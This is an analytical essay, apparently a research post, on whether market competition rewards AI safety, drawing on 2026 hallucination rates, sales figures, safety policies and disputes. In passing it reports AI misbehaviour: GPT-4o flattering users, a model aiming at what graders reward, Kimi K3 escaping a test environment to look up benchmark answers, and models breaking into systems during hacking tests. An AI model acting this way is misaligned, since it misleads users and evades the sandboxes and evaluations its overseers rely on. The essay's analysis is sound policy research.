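Sales would be better evidence, but most customers couldn't have bought Argon or Carbon when Artificial Analysis tested them, because Google had opened both only to selected users. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra, so the lower price might explain any increase in sales.

Some buyers also have good reason to choose a model that guesses. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives enough detail on two models in September to calculate what a buyer would get from 1,000 questions.

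| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 500 | 75 | 425 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 630 | 189 | 181 |

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the buyer and a wrong one costs L. Argon is the better choice if

500 − 75L > 630 − 189L, so L must be more than about 1.14

A hospital that loses three times as much from a wrong answer as it gains from a right one would net 275 from Argon and 63 from Astra. Someone who wants ideas to check later would do better with Astra. The guessing rate also depends on the questions. Argon's fell from 15% in September to 4% in October, after the firm updated the test.

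OpenRouter is a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. In *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) reports that 22% of what OpenRouter customers spent on writing code in November went to Opus 5.5 and 6.4% to Carbon. Opus got the larger share although it guessed far more often and cost more per task in Artificial Analysis' tests. These figures don't show much about hospitals either, because a programmer can run code to see whether it works, so a wrong attempt does little harm. Opus was also slightly ahead on coding.

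Developers behave as if customers care about made-up answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI cut its guessing rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, without losing accuracy. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, advertised a fall in false claims from 23.4% to 8.3% on its own test. These improvements came after outsiders could compare models, which gives some support to premise 3. But the progress didn't last everywhere. Between one model and the next, Google's rate rose from 4% to 11% and OpenAI's from 50% to 59%.

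A developer can also advertise its own, more flattering number. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch post first listed GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then changed it to 2% within hours. OpenAI said it had corrected the figures to reflect its best estimate of the model's performance. Artificial Analysis put the rate at 51% because it used different questions and counted differently. A customer who saw only one of these figures could easily misjudge how far to trust the model.

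### Flattery that users liked at first

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people excessively, and users posted examples of it praising terrible ideas. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised fixes "asap", and the company began withdrawing the update the next day. Customers could see the fault and complained about it, and OpenAI fixed it in days without any regulator stepping in.

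OpenAI reported, however, that some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model was slightly off. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery. The new version did well on those tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had also started to use customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and thought this might have weakened the influences that had kept flattery in check.

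So the market rewarded the flattery at first and punished it only later. A user who is told their business plan is brilliant may well press thumbs-up, and the problem becomes obvious only after many such conversations are made public. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users objected that it soon restored the old model for paying customers. Many of them missed its warmth, which is different from flattery, but warmer models can also be less reliable, and customers who want the warmth may accept that or not notice it.

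Premise 1 is unclear about whether buyers choose in the moment or after reflection. A published flattery score would help a company choosing a system for its staff, because the company can decide in advance what it wants. The score would help someone less if they open an app late at night and keep using whichever model feels kindest.

Customers are better at noticing a model that doesn't do what they asked. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports mostly negative feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants. Mowshowitz thinks it aims for what an automated grader would rate highly, and considers it fairly misaligned. Altman admitted at the launch that the models needed to be nicer to work with, and said OpenAI would prioritise this in its next releases. If Mowshowitz is right, customers are pressing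 OpenAI to fix a real alignment fault, at least where the fault annoys them.

### Hacking skills that Moonshot removed

Buyers have much less reason to care about public safety. A model's ability to break into computers, for example, mainly threatens people other than the buyer. In October 2026, Moonshot voluntarily gave up some of that ability.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it, and Moonshot cannot recall it. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material.

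The cut left the new model no less dangerous than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had solved only 33.3%. It removed about a sixth of the gain in hacking ability. Outsiders can test the released model but not the uncut version, so they have to take Moonshot's word for how much the cut achieved. People who download the model may also be able to train the missing skills back into it.

The cut did not visibly hurt the product. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Its use on OpenRouter rose by more than 999% in the month to late November, but from almost nothing, since it was released on 23 October. Its share of spending is more informative. K3.1 Pro took 10.1% of what customers spent on writing code there, second only to Opus 5.5.

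Moonshot therefore doesn't seem to have lost many users over the cut, but nothing suggests it gained any. Nobody knows how the uncut version would have sold, and most programmers wouldn't notice the difference. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) also warns that the platform's figures leave out developers' own services and apps, so they don't measure shares of the whole market.

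The most heavily used model on OpenRouter at the time belonged to DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the hacking tasks, slightly more than K3.1 Pro. *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化*, from the Chinese technology site DoNews, attributes the lead of a newer version of that model to low prices, better coding and the ease of switching from the old one. The model's popularity therefore doesn't show that customers chose it for its hacking ability. Customers on the platform do respond to price. When MiniMax, a third Chinese developer, began charging for a model that had been free, use of it fell by about 55%.

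Moonshot may have had governments in mind more than customers. British and American government testers had jointly examined Kimi K3 in July (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model's safeguards did not block work on cyberattacks, and it helped without resistance. The White House had also accused Moonshot that month of using banned Nvidia chips. Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) links the cut in hacking ability to growing fears of attacks that use AI. If officials were the intended audience, the case supports a version of premise 1 in which governments reward visible safety. It is too early to tell whether rivals will make similar cuts.

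### Sales after the incidents of 2026

If customers punished unsafe conduct towards strangers, Anthropic should have suffered in the third quarter of 2026, when it disclosed its models' break-ins during hacking tests. Few AI failures have received such detailed publicity.

Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.956 billion in the third quarter, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. This was 47% more than in the second quarter and twelve times as much as a year earlier. Growth had slowed, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. In the second quarter, revenue had risen by about 144%, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion.

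The slowdown has more obvious causes than customers' reactions to the incidents, though those might explain part of it. Mowshowitz lists customers' dislike of several Claude models, strong competition from GPT-6 Astra, problems with Anthropic's data retention terms, and perhaps the season. New prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million.

Revenue is also a slow and imprecise measure of customers' reactions. The first disclosure came a month into the quarter, and large companies can't change suppliers in a week. Anthropic spent $5 billion renting computing power at short notice, at well above its usual cost, which suggests it had more demand than it could easily serve. If so, some customers could have left or held back without much effect on sales. But its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before, which rules out a mass departure.

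Economists would expect this from an externality. The known victims were outside companies, and a bank that uses Claude to write software lost nothing when a model entered a security company's database. The bank might have worried that its own agents would behave as recklessly, but it would have needed a clearly safer alternative, and Meta and Google had similar incidents. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had also escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online, and many people were using its successor two months later.

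Developers can also earn money from customers who break their rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that the flagged customers had violated Anthropic's usage policies or commercial terms, and that the company warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth. At third-quarter sales, 5% to 7% would be roughly $850 million to $1.2 billion. Some of the violations may not have been dangerous, since commercial terms can cover matters unrelated to safety. But a developer that enforces its safety rules has to turn away paying customers, and a rival can accept them.

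### A large buyer that objected to restrictions

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest case of a buyer rejecting a safeguard. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence contracts.

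The courts disagreed about this. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

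The Pentagon understood exactly what the restrictions would do, so better information would not have changed its mind. The restrictions limited what the Pentagon could do and mostly protected other people. When restrictions work this way, premise 1 fails, and verification could even hurt the careful developer by helping such a buyer find the supplier with the fewest limits.

The Pentagon could answer that it rejected a supplier's control, not safety itself, since elected governments, not companies, should decide how an army uses its tools, and the law already restricts that use. This is a serious argument, but the effect on developers' incentives is much the same, because a developer that insists on such limits can still lose a very large customer. Anthropic could afford to because its other sales were growing so fast, but a smaller company might have given in.

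### What happens when a rival drops its safeguards

Developers' safety policies show what they expect from competition. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have actually changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

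Anthropic's scaling policy had a similar clause until the company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under that clause, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

The reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse. If criminals can already get a recipe for a weapon from one company's model, blocking it in another protects few people. The reasoning is much weaker for misalignment, because a second system that might escape its developer's control adds its own danger, whatever the first one does.

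These clauses also count against the more hopeful reading of premise 1. If customers reliably preferred systems with better safeguards, a company could keep its safeguards and gain customers from a rival that dropped them. A company that reserves the right to lower its safeguards after a rival does presumably doubts that customers would respond this way. Still, the clauses are only precautions, and the companies justify them by saying that their safeguards would then make little difference, not that they would lose sales.

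### Adler's case against relying on a race to the top

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepts that competition makes some systems safer. Customers complain about an untrustworthy model, and once one company finds a fix, its rivals have to find one too. But he argues in his 2025 essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* that pressure to be safer does not ensure that nobody acts unsafely. Every relevant developer has to adopt practices that are safe enough, which he calls the adoption problem.

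Adler's example is the written safety framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Meta followed 17 months later. He concludes that if this is a race to the top, it isn't a very fast one. He grants that Anthropic has not, as far as he knows, claimed that such a race is sufficient. He also wants governments to raise the minimum standard. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why the AI Race Undermines Safety*, he discusses international rules and audits that might have to come before anyone trains a superintelligent model.

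Public safety depends heavily on the company that is slowest to adopt good safety practices. Suppose five developers each add two percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, for a total of about 10%. If four of them copy one another's best practices and cut their share to half a point each, the total falls to 4%. That is a large improvement, but half of the remaining risk now comes from the fifth developer, and the other four could not get the total below 2% even if they made their own systems perfectly safe. With private safety, by contrast, the fifth developer's customers bear most of the harm, and everyone else can buy from another developer.

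Amodei's defenders can point out that the practice did spread to at least 12 companies. Meta's delay may also have had more to do with governments than with customers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and 15 other companies promised to publish such frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework just before the Paris summit opened. The public promise and its deadline seem to explain the timing better than a sudden demand from advertisers or app users.

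Developers now also commonly publish a system card, a long report on a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, covers biological and cyber risks, the model's ability to improve AI, and a form of deception. In October, Google held back the general release of Gemini 4 Carbon, which then led the Intelligence Index, to collect feedback and improve the model's guardrails. Franzen reports that only selected cybersecurity defenders got access at first. By late November, customers on OpenRouter were paying to use the model. So a leading developer was willing to wait at least a short time, although rivals released better models within weeks.

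Companies can adopt most of these practices without giving up much. Publishing a system card is a small burden compared with a four-month delay, and it does not commit a developer to act on a bad result. The safety practices that spread easily between companies may therefore be the visible ones that require little sacrifice, as premise 5 would lead us to fear.

### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic has built its reputation on safety more than any other leading developer, and businesses buy a great deal from it. In September 2026, it had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, including about 250 that had each brought in more than $10 million. This shows at least that a company with a reputation for caution can compete.

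It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's reputation for safety research wins customers, because Claude models were also among the best at writing code. A company that wanted only the best coding assistant would often have chosen Anthropic anyway. When customers disliked some of Anthropic's models in 2026, its growth slowed even though its reputation had not disappeared, which is weak evidence that customers care more about quality than about that reputation.

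Anthropic sends investors a mixed message about safety. The cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's unusual legal structure as consistent with its commitment to safety and responsibility. But Mowshowitz thinks the original October filing plays down the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If investors rewarded such sacrifices, the company would have good reason to advertise them.

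None of this evidence measures how much buyers would pay for proven safety. To measure that, researchers would have to offer buyers systems that differ only in price and proven safety, and no well-known choice experiment or procurement survey has done this for frontier AI. The experiment with lemons came fairly close, but its prices were fixed and its systems differed in accuracy rather than safety.

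Developers have sometimes had the two versions of a model needed to test whether customers would pay more for the safer one. Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without the material on cyberattacks, and Anthropic trained Mythos 5 with and without the exercises that taught it to give up on impossible tasks. Each company released only one version, so customers never chose between them. Selling an unsafe version just to learn what buyers would pay would be reckless when the risk falls on third parties. But a developer could safely test demand for a model that guesses less by offering two settings of the same model, one that says "I don't know" more often and one that answers more questions, and seeing which customers pay extra for the first.
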